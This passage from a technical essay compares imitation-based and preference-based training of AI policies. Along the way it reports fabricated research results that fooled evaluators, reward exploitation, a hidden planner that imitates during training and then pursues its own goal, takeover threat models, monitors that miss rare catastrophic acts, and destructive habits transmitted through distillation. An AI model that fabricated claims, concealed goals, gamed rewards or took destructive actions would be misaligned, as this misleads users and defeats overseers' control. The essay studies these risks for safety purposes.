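The hardest test of RAL used abstracts of research proposals funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A 32-billion-parameter policy received only a proposal's title and had to write a plausible abstract. The judge had 235 billion parameters and trained on about 20,000 real abstracts and the policy's current and past output.

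Evaluators then received a title with one real and one generated abstract, and had to identify the generated one. The human evaluators all had a PhD in a biomedical field or were studying for one. The table shows how often they and a panel of five language models chose wrongly:

| Source of the generated abstract | People fooled | Language models fooled |
|---|---|---|
| RAL | 55% | 35% |
| Same model before RAL | 44% | at most 4% |
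| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 0% |

RAL's 55% result with human evaluators has a margin of error of 9 points, so they did no better than guessing. But they had already found the untrained model hard to detect, so the results from the language-model evaluators are better evidence that training made a difference. The language-model evaluators still identified RAL's abstracts about two thirds of the time, so the policy hadn't fully matched the real ones. The commercial models worked only from a prompt, and the test measured how closely the generated abstracts resembled NIH abstracts, not the quality of their research ideas.

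The policy seems to have learned more than vocabulary. Bou and colleagues read some of its output and found that later abstracts contained hypotheses based on supposed preliminary findings, aims that would test those hypotheses, and experiments to rule out other explanations. In one abstract that fooled all five language models and most of the human evaluators, the applicants report that their treatment for kidney injury worked better in mice than the leading drug candidate, but the policy had invented the applicants, the treatment and the mice.

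The training rewards such inventions. Suppose that 80% of real abstracts report preliminary results and that the policy never reports any because it has none. The best discriminator gives an abstract without results a D of 0.2/(0.2 + 1), or about 0.17, and an abstract with results a D close to 1. It can't distinguish a real experiment from an invented one because it receives only the title and the text.

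The prompt asked for a plausible abstract, so invention was part of the task. The same reward would be dangerous for an assistant whose users assume that its reports are true. Bou and colleagues propose giving real research results to both the policy and the judge, which would let the judge check claims against them. Switching to a preference reward wouldn't be enough, because a reviewer who can't check the data would probably also prefer an abstract with data to one without.

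### Beating the demonstrators

Brown and colleagues showed in 2019 that a policy can learn to outperform poor demonstrations if someone ranks them. Their method, T-REX, uses the Bradley-Terry model to fit a reward to pairs of clips, so that the clip from the better demonstration gets a higher total. It then trains a policy to maximize that reward. If three robots run 100, 200 and 300 metres and the longer runs are ranked higher, the learned reward may increase with distance and be higher still for 400 metres. A discriminator would favour the distances the three robots ran.

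For eight Atari games, they used 12 recordings of a partly trained policy, ranked by true score. T-REX beat the best recording in seven games:

| Game | Best demonstration | GAIL | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 0.28 | 221 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 0 | 32,346 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 370 | 1,033 |
| Pong | –6 | –21 | –2 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 0 |

GAIL's Atari scores don't show how much competence resemblance can teach, because GAN-based methods struggled on Atari at the time even with nearly perfect demonstrations. Simulated robots give a fairer comparison. GAIL and plain copying usually did no better there than the average demonstration, while T-REX beat the best demonstration at every level of demonstration quality on two of the three robots.

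The rankings didn't have to be perfect. When Brown and colleagues replaced the true ranking with choices by online workers, which were right for 63% to 88% of pairs depending on the game, T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. It also beat the best of several novice human players in three of five games. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) removed the need for a human judge by adding random noise to a copied policy to produce ranked demonstrations.

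But a reward fitted to poor play can be inaccurate for good play. T-REX scored zero in Hero, and in Pong its reward was higher for long games without a clear winner. Its huge score in Q\*bert came from repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appeared in none of the recordings. The learned reward predicted true scores poorly in that game, so the success was partly luck.

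More recent evidence comes from language models, starting with Stiennon and colleagues' summaries, which people preferred to the human-written ones. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared copying with a learned score on a task where success is measurable. They fine-tuned open models on 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. This fine-tuning increased opinion change by only 0.26 points on a 100-point scale, too little to distinguish from zero. They also trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's belief. Using it to choose the best of at least 12 replies at each turn added 2.32 points.

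The reward model was trained on 56,283 conversations, many more than the fine-tuning used, and it predicted a measured outcome instead of a rater's preference. The result therefore supports maximizing a learned score in general more than it supports learning that score from human comparisons. The gain was smaller, about 0.6 points, for models that large companies had already trained extensively. Where the methods Hackenburg and colleagues tested made a model more persuasive, they also made its claims less accurate.

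Some AI systems now persuade people better than human experts do in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI changed attitudes by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did, although the canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. An AI that imitated the canvassers perfectly would only have matched them. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one kind of training.

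### When nobody can do the task well

A discriminator needs examples of good work, but people don't always have to produce them. A program can create a factoring problem and its answer by multiplying two large primes, even if nobody could solve the problem directly. Past events supply the correct answers to old forecasting questions. Learning to match such examples could take a policy well beyond human ability.

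For other tasks, the only references are people's best attempts. Suppose these succeed 5% of the time and the policy somehow learns to succeed 50% of the time. A discriminator that could recognize success would give a successful answer a D of 0.05/(0.05 + 0.5), or 0.09, and a failed one 0.95/(0.95 + 0.5), or 0.66. Training would then make the policy fail more often. A discriminator that couldn't recognize success wouldn't have this effect, but it wouldn't have helped the policy improve either.

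Training on a preference score doesn't limit a policy to the skill people can demonstrate, provided they can recognize a better attempt than they could make themselves. People still prefer successful attempts when success becomes common, so the score keeps rewarding it. T-REX also shows that the attempts being compared can all be poor, but the policy then depends on the reward being accurate for levels of performance that nobody has ranked.

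If people can neither do the task nor judge it, a discriminator reward trains the policy to reproduce their attempts, including the failures. A preference reward trains it to produce whatever convinces the judges. The resulting policy could be better or worse than the people it learned from, and the judges' approval wouldn't show which.

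## When a reference distribution is a safe target

A policy that perfectly matches its demonstrators does only what they do. If they would never sabotage a power station, a good discriminator would classify any episode containing sabotage as the policy's and give it almost no reward. Developers would therefore not have to list every catastrophe in advance.

### Why a good imitator should avoid catastrophe

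Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply this argument to human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they did. An AI system that took control and then let humanity die out would be a very poor imitation of a person on both counts. They contrast imitators with agents that plan over the long term, which developers train to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. They want regulators to restrict those agents without burdening imitators.

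The argument is weaker for situations that no demonstrator has faced. People may have failed to take total control because they lacked the opportunity. Some would probably take it if they could, and an accurate imitator of them might too. The imitator would still be unlikely to accept extinction, but it might commit fraud or abuse its access to a computer system, as people sometimes do.

Cohen and Hutter are also writing about supervised learning, in which a system learns to predict a person's next action. Discriminator training has the same target but uses reinforcement learning to reach it, so the policy may be unsafe during training even if the target is safe. Until the policy matches the demonstrators, it earns reward for whatever the discriminator misclassifies as a demonstration, which may be something no person would do.

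### Whether imitating planners produces a planner

David Krueger objected in 2019 that imitating people might produce a dangerous planner. As Cohen and Hutter reconstruct the objection, "achieve this goal in the best way" is often a simpler rule than "achieve this goal as a person would". An imitator might learn the simpler rule from cases where people happened to act well. It would then pursue similar goals in the best way, which for many goals means first taking control of anything that could interfere.

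Suppose the demonstrators plan a week ahead when they book travel or repair software. A policy that plans years ahead might behave identically on these tasks, because none of them gives it a reason to act differently. Its behaviour would differ from theirs only when a longer plan became useful.

Cohen and Hutter reply that an imitator must account for all its training data, which show people being a bit lazy and settling for good enough results. "Act like a person, except in these contexts, where you act optimally" is a more complicated rule than "act like a person". They also think the objection confuses two kinds of competence. A person who spends hours on the wording of a paper is working carefully, but does not seize the world's resources to make sure the paper gets finished. A system clever enough to take over the world should be able to learn this difference.

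The reply is convincing for a system trained on a broad record of human behaviour. It is less convincing for one trained only on short tasks, where both rules predict the same actions and the data therefore provide no evidence for the human rule over the other. A discriminator wouldn't help, because it would receive only the same short episodes, with no information about how the policy chose its actions.

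In another version of the worry, which Cohen and Hutter adapt from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, a planner hidden in part of a network has its own goal. It imitates people during training so that training won't change it, then pursues its goal after release. Cohen and Hutter answer that this part would do nothing useful during training, because it would only approve the output of another part that works out what a person would do. Training would therefore tend to replace it with something simpler or more useful.

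They concede that the argument isn't conclusive, partly because it depends on whether the two parts share parameters. It is also harder to apply to a discriminator reward, because planning how to appear human might itself be rewarded.

### Meeting the policy halfway

A discriminator may rely on something the policy can't copy, such as the sketches an engineer draws to explain a design. It then gives all the policy's explanations a low reward, however good they are.

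In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Paul Christiano proposes that the human should adapt too. The human always completes the task but tries to make the discriminator think the AI did it, while the AI tries to make the discriminator think the human did it. In the example, the engineer would stop drawing and explain the designs in words. If the discriminator can tell success from failure, the AI must succeed to pass for the human, because the human always succeeds.

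This scheme can teach the AI any task that it and the human can both do in ways the evaluator can't tell apart. Christiano calls this the intersection of their abilities, and it can be smaller than either one's abilities. For example, a person who can only walk and a robot that can only crawl share no way of moving. Teaching the AI tasks outside the intersection would require other methods, such as having AI assistants help the human.

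Christiano argues that the approach is safe because only the human chooses actions for their effects on the world, while the AI and the evaluator are just trying to win a guessing game. An evaluator that recognizes catastrophic actions would attribute them to the AI, since the human wouldn't take them, and developers could block any action attributed to the AI. After training, the AI would usually act alone. In occasional checks, the system would pause before acting, the human would propose an action without knowing the AI's choice, and the evaluator would try to identify which action was the AI's.

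The proposal includes no experiment, and it requires a human who understands the evaluator well enough to fool it, which may be difficult if the evaluator is a large neural network. The safety claim is clearest when the evaluator judges a proposed action before the agent takes it. If a discriminator scores long episodes after they end, training selects actions for their effects, but only for effects that make the episode look human.

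### How common a rare act can become

Suppose that demonstrators commit some disastrous act in one episode in a million. Developers train a policy on a score that favours the act, and limit the policy's KL divergence from the demonstrators to 10 nats (the unit of KL divergence when it uses natural logarithms). If the policy commits the act with probability p, it stays closest to the demonstrators by keeping all its other behaviour in their proportions. The divergence is then

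p ln(p/0.000001) + (1 – p) ln((1 – p)/0.999999)

When p is 1, this is ln 1,000,000, or 13.8, which exceeds the limit. When p is 0.76, the first term is 10.29 and the second is –0.34, so the total is just under 10. The limit therefore allows the probability of a one-in-a-million act to rise to about 76%. If demonstrators committed the act once in a billion episodes, the limit would still allow a probability of 52%.

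A quantilizer limits rare acts much more tightly. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked. A quantilizer ranks the reference behaviour by score and samples at random from the best fraction q, so it gives any behaviour y a probability of at most μ(y)/q. If harm is never negative, then

quantilizer's average harm ≤ Σ (μ(y)/q) × harm(y) = (1/q) × demonstrators' average harm

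With q = 0.01, the probability of the one-in-a-million act can rise to at most one in 10,000. A quantilizer's KL divergence from the demonstrators is ln(1/q), so a quantilizer that uses all 10 nats has q = 1/22,026. Even then, it commits the act at most 2.2% of the time, compared with 76% under the KL limit alone. KL divergence is an average, so a policy can use all 10 nats on one act, whereas a quantilizer limits every act separately. Best-of-n sampling gives a similar guarantee, with n in place of 1/q, because a harmful answer can be chosen only if it is one of the n samples.

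A third calculation concerns detection. Suppose a policy matches its demonstrators except that it commits a catastrophic act in 1% of episodes and they never do. A perfect discriminator receives equal numbers of episodes from each. It recognizes the catastrophic ones with certainty. Any other episode has a 1/(1 + 0.99), or 50.25%, chance of being a demonstration, so its best guess is always "demonstration". It is right about every demonstration and about 1% of the policy's episodes, so its accuracy is

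0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 50.5%

Developers who monitor only this accuracy would probably conclude that the policy had matched its demonstrators. The reward is more informative, because a perfect discriminator gives the catastrophic act a D of zero. But a real discriminator has to learn this from examples. If the policy committed the act once in a million answers, a training run of 2 million answers would contain only about two examples of it.

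### When to quantilize and when to copy

In the toy case, suppose again that the true scores of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 0, but the reward model wrongly gives C a score of 2. The table compares two quantilizers with the demonstrators and with a policy trained under a KL penalty with β = 0.5:

| Policy | A | B | C | Average measured score | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators (q = 1) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
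| Quantilizer, q = 0.4 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 0 |
| KL penalty | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 0.27 |

The moderate quantilizer does much better than the demonstrators, while the extreme one always chooses what the reward model overrates. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a guarantee that explains both results. If the measured score overstates the demonstrators' average quality by k and never understates anything, a quantilizer's true score is at least its measured score minus k/q. Here k is 0.2, so the guaranteed minimum is 0.75 for the moderate quantilizer (q = 0.4) and 0 for the extreme one (q = 0.1), and these equal their true scores.

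The best strategy depends on how wrong the score can be. Carey proves that quantilizing has the best guarantee when the score can overrate behaviour by any amount but underrate it only by a limited amount. When overrating is limited and underrating isn't, the best guarantee comes from either maximizing the score or copying the demonstrators. When neither error is limited, only copying has any guarantee. This is a strong theoretical reason to prefer copying when developers can't say how wrong a reward might be.

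Carey's experiments with a simulated car, a hopping robot and a pinball game were less decisive. Agents that maximized a flawed reward exploited it in all three. The robot, for example, earned reward for leaning forward, so it fell over instead of walking. Quantilizers did better than these agents in every experiment, but they clearly outperformed plain copying only with the robot.

Taylor also found that ordinary quantilizers do badly when decisions repeat. Ten separate decisions with q = 0.1 can make a harmful sequence up to ten billion times as likely as it was among the demonstrators.

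### When the penalty points at an imitator

Developers usually can't measure a policy's divergence from its demonstrators, so they measure its divergence from a model trained to imitate them. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the demonstrators never commit a disastrous act, but the imitator can't rule it out and gives it a probability of one in a million. A policy that commits the act 76% of the time is within 10 nats of the imitator, so a limit of 10 nats would allow it. The policy's divergence from the demonstrators is infinite, so any finite limit on that divergence would prevent the act.

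An imitator can have this flaw and still score very well on the usual measure, the forward KL divergence, which its training minimizes. The forward KL averages over what demonstrators do, so giving a one-in-a-million chance to something they never do adds only about 0.000001 to it.

Cohen and colleagues analyse the problem with algorithmic information theory, which treats a behaviour as simple if a short program can produce it. Their ideal imitator assigns weight to every program that could have produced the demonstrations, with more weight on shorter ones. One such program is "act like the demonstrators until some event that has never happened before, then maximize the reward". It fits the demonstrations as well as "act like the demonstrators" does, so they can't rule it out.

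If the first program is n bits longer than the second, its weight is smaller by a factor of 2ⁿ, and adopting it adds about n ln 2 nats to the policy's KL divergence from the reference. A limit of ten nats would allow 14 extra bits. A real program of this kind would probably need far more, but the policy incurs this divergence only once, however long it goes on maximizing the reward. More demonstrations help only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

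Nobody can build this ideal imitator, so the researchers also tested a real one, the open language model Mixtral. They trained an agent to write a teacher's lines in a conversation while Mixtral wrote the student's, and rewarded the agent when a classifier rated the student's replies as positive. The agent's KL divergence from Mixtral could not exceed 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation.

With a KL allowance of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the classifier rated as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. The agent used much of its allowance in the first few turns. After that, silence was a likely continuation and added very little to the KL. With 10 nats, the agent fell silent less reliably. GPT-3.5 preferred ordinary Mixtral transcripts to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent's 85%.

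Under a limit of 10 nats, a policy can always do something that the imitator does in about one of every 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from real teachers than from the imitator, but this is a judgement, not a measurement. The experiment supports the claim that a policy can switch to a simple behaviour with little divergence from the imitator. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test whether maximizing a reward is simple.

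Their proposed solution is a pessimistic imitator that asks for help. It keeps every model of the demonstrators that is still plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. Suppose three models remain:

| Model | Action 1 | Action 2 | Disastrous act | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | – |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | – |
| Third | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | – |
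| Pessimistic imitator | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |

If one of the plausible models is correct, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrators do. A penalty for diverging from the imitator is therefore at least as strict as a penalty for diverging from the demonstrators. In theory, requests for help also become rare over time.

Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the group might miss an important possibility. The guarantee also covers only acts that demonstrators never commit, so an act they commit once in a million episodes could still become common, even without the heavy-tailed reward errors that weaken KL penalties further.

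### Demonstrations with faults and gaps

A discriminator compares the policy with real demonstrations, so it doesn't need an imitator, but it also trains the policy to match the demonstrations' faults. Even a very low rate of bad conduct can be too high for a widely used system. A fault that occurs once in a million answers might never appear in one person's career, but a chatbot that gives a billion answers a day would repeat it a thousand times.

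Demonstrations also can't cover every situation. Cohen and colleagues point out that developers of self-driving cars keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. The discriminator has no demonstrations to compare with there, so its reward is unreliable. A more capable policy may reach unprecedented situations more often. For example, a policy that can break into secure servers could face choices that few demonstrators ever had.

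### When the demonstrators are AI models

Many recent discriminator experiments, including GAD and VARL's arithmetic puzzles, use demonstrations from AI models. Cohen and Hutter's argument doesn't cover these cases, because it depends on what people would do.

A model can also pass on a trait through data that seem to have nothing to do with the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers told a model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. Another model, fine-tuned on those numbers, sometimes began to favour cats too.

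Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested whether a dangerous habit can spread this way. They trained a teacher model to delete files and accounts, then had it write plans for safe tasks such as listing directories. They discarded every plan that mentioned deletion and fine-tuned a student, a copy of the original model, on the rest. In a simulated environment, the student irreversibly destroyed something in 34% of episodes, compared with 6% for the original model. A control student, whose teacher had learned reversible actions instead, did so in 11%, so the training format explains some but not most of the increase.

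A language model checked the filtered plans for destructive intent and removed only one of 1,200, which didn't reduce the effect. Dang and colleagues couldn't identify what transmitted the habit. The results also varied widely between runs. In a simpler test, the student first chose a destructive action on 9% to 60% of tasks, depending on the run. All the models used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. If the effect depends on LoRA, as the title *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* suggests, it may not carry over to full training.

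Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, found a similar effect between different model families. They trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to accept harm to people in pursuit of its goals and another to avoid it. Both copies and the original then answered science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only correct answers and used them to fine-tune smaller models. The table shows how often two of these students avoided harming people in management scenarios where doing so had a cost:

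| Training | Qwen2.5, 7B | Granite 4.1, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm-avoiding teacher | 58.7% | 51.5% |
| Original teacher | 45.6% | 44.7% |
| Harm-accepting teacher | 31.0% | 28.1% |
| Original teacher, then DPO | 52.1% | 72.5% |
| Harm-accepting teacher, then DPO | 39.3% | 65.5% |

DPO on general safety comparisons made the students more cautious, but those with the harm-accepting teacher remained less cautious than those with the original one. Rewriting the answers with another model didn't remove this difference. Excluding from training the 2% of tokens where the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers would have continued differently didn't remove it either, but it cut the gap between their students by 29% for Qwen and 59% for Granite. The effect was weaker with Mistral teachers, and there was no consistent effect on whether students refused harmful requests.

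Tang and Yen also had students write their own answers, which the teachers only scored. The students still diverged: Granite avoided harm 33% of the time under the harm-accepting teacher and 43% under the harm-avoiding one. This method minimizes the reverse KL, as the logit reward does with an ideal discriminator, so discriminator training could have a similar effect. But a discriminator learns from samples rather than the teacher's probabilities and might miss such subtle differences, or a feature map might remove them. Neither study tested a discriminator.

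Training a student model on a teacher's scores can fail even when the teacher has no bad habits. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), one student gained 16 percentage points in mathematics, while another ended up producing a narrow set of pathological outputs that its teacher rated highly.

Inheritance can also help developers investigate a suspicious model. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, trained students on the output of models that conceal a behaviour. When asked, the students admitted to the behaviour significantly more often than their teachers did. The students seem to have inherited the knowledge more readily than the tendency to hide it. The difference largely disappeared when student and teacher didn't share a pretrained model.

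### When each method is safer

Matching leaves a harmful act about as common as it is in the demonstrations. Preference training makes it rarer if the reward model rates it correctly and more common if it doesn't. Suppose that the anchor matches the demonstrators, β is 0.5, and the reward model scores the act 2 points below the alternatives when it is right and 2 points above them when it is wrong. Relative to the alternatives, the act then becomes exp(4), or about 55, times less or more likely:

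| Act's frequency in demonstrations | After preference training, if rated correctly | If rated wrongly | Break-even chance of a wrong rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 55 million | 1 in 18,000 | 1.8% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 86% | 11% |
| 50% | 1.8% | 98% | 50% |

The last column gives the chance of a wrong rating at which both methods produce the act equally often on average. For a very rare act, preference training is safer only if developers are more than 98% sure that the reward model rates the act correctly. With weaker optimization (β = 2), they need to be only 73% sure. When half of the demonstrations contain the act, they need to be only more than 50% sure.

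Matching the reference distribution is therefore safer when the demonstrations are good and the main danger is a rare but severe error in the reward. The demonstrations also have to cover the situations the policy will face, and the discriminator's input has to include whatever makes an action harmful. Running a chemical plant within its normal range might qualify, if careful operators have recorded years of instrument readings along with their decisions. Those records would be of little use in an unprecedented fault, when the policy should probably call an operator. The calculation also assumes an exact match, which real training never achieves.

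A preference score is safer when demonstrations are often bad and judges can reliably tell which ones are. For example, many demonstrators may repeat a medical myth that doctors would recognize when comparing answers. The judges also have to recognize harm in the answers they compare, including answers from a policy trained to please them.

A policy can learn to avoid some harms only if someone labels them as harmful. Pharmacists might never recommend one combination of drugs because it is deadly and another because it is merely unusual. If neither appears in 10,000 demonstrations, a discriminator has no basis for treating them differently. Their absence doesn't even show that recommending them is extremely rare, since something with a true rate of three in 10,000 has about a 5% chance of not appearing in the sample. A judge who knows that the first combination is deadly can mark down a single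 answer that recommends it.

Results from Dang and colleagues' student models suggest that naming a harm can work where examples failed. When a prompt explicitly forbade destructive actions, the models took them 0% to 3% of the time in all but one test, where the rate was 14%. Although the prompt was an instruction rather than a reward, a rater or a written rubric can name the harm in the same way during training.

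Preference training can also make a policy avoid too much. After DPO, Tang and Yen's Granite student with the original teacher avoided harming people much more often. But when only property was at risk, it chose the practical option 69% of the time, down from 86%.
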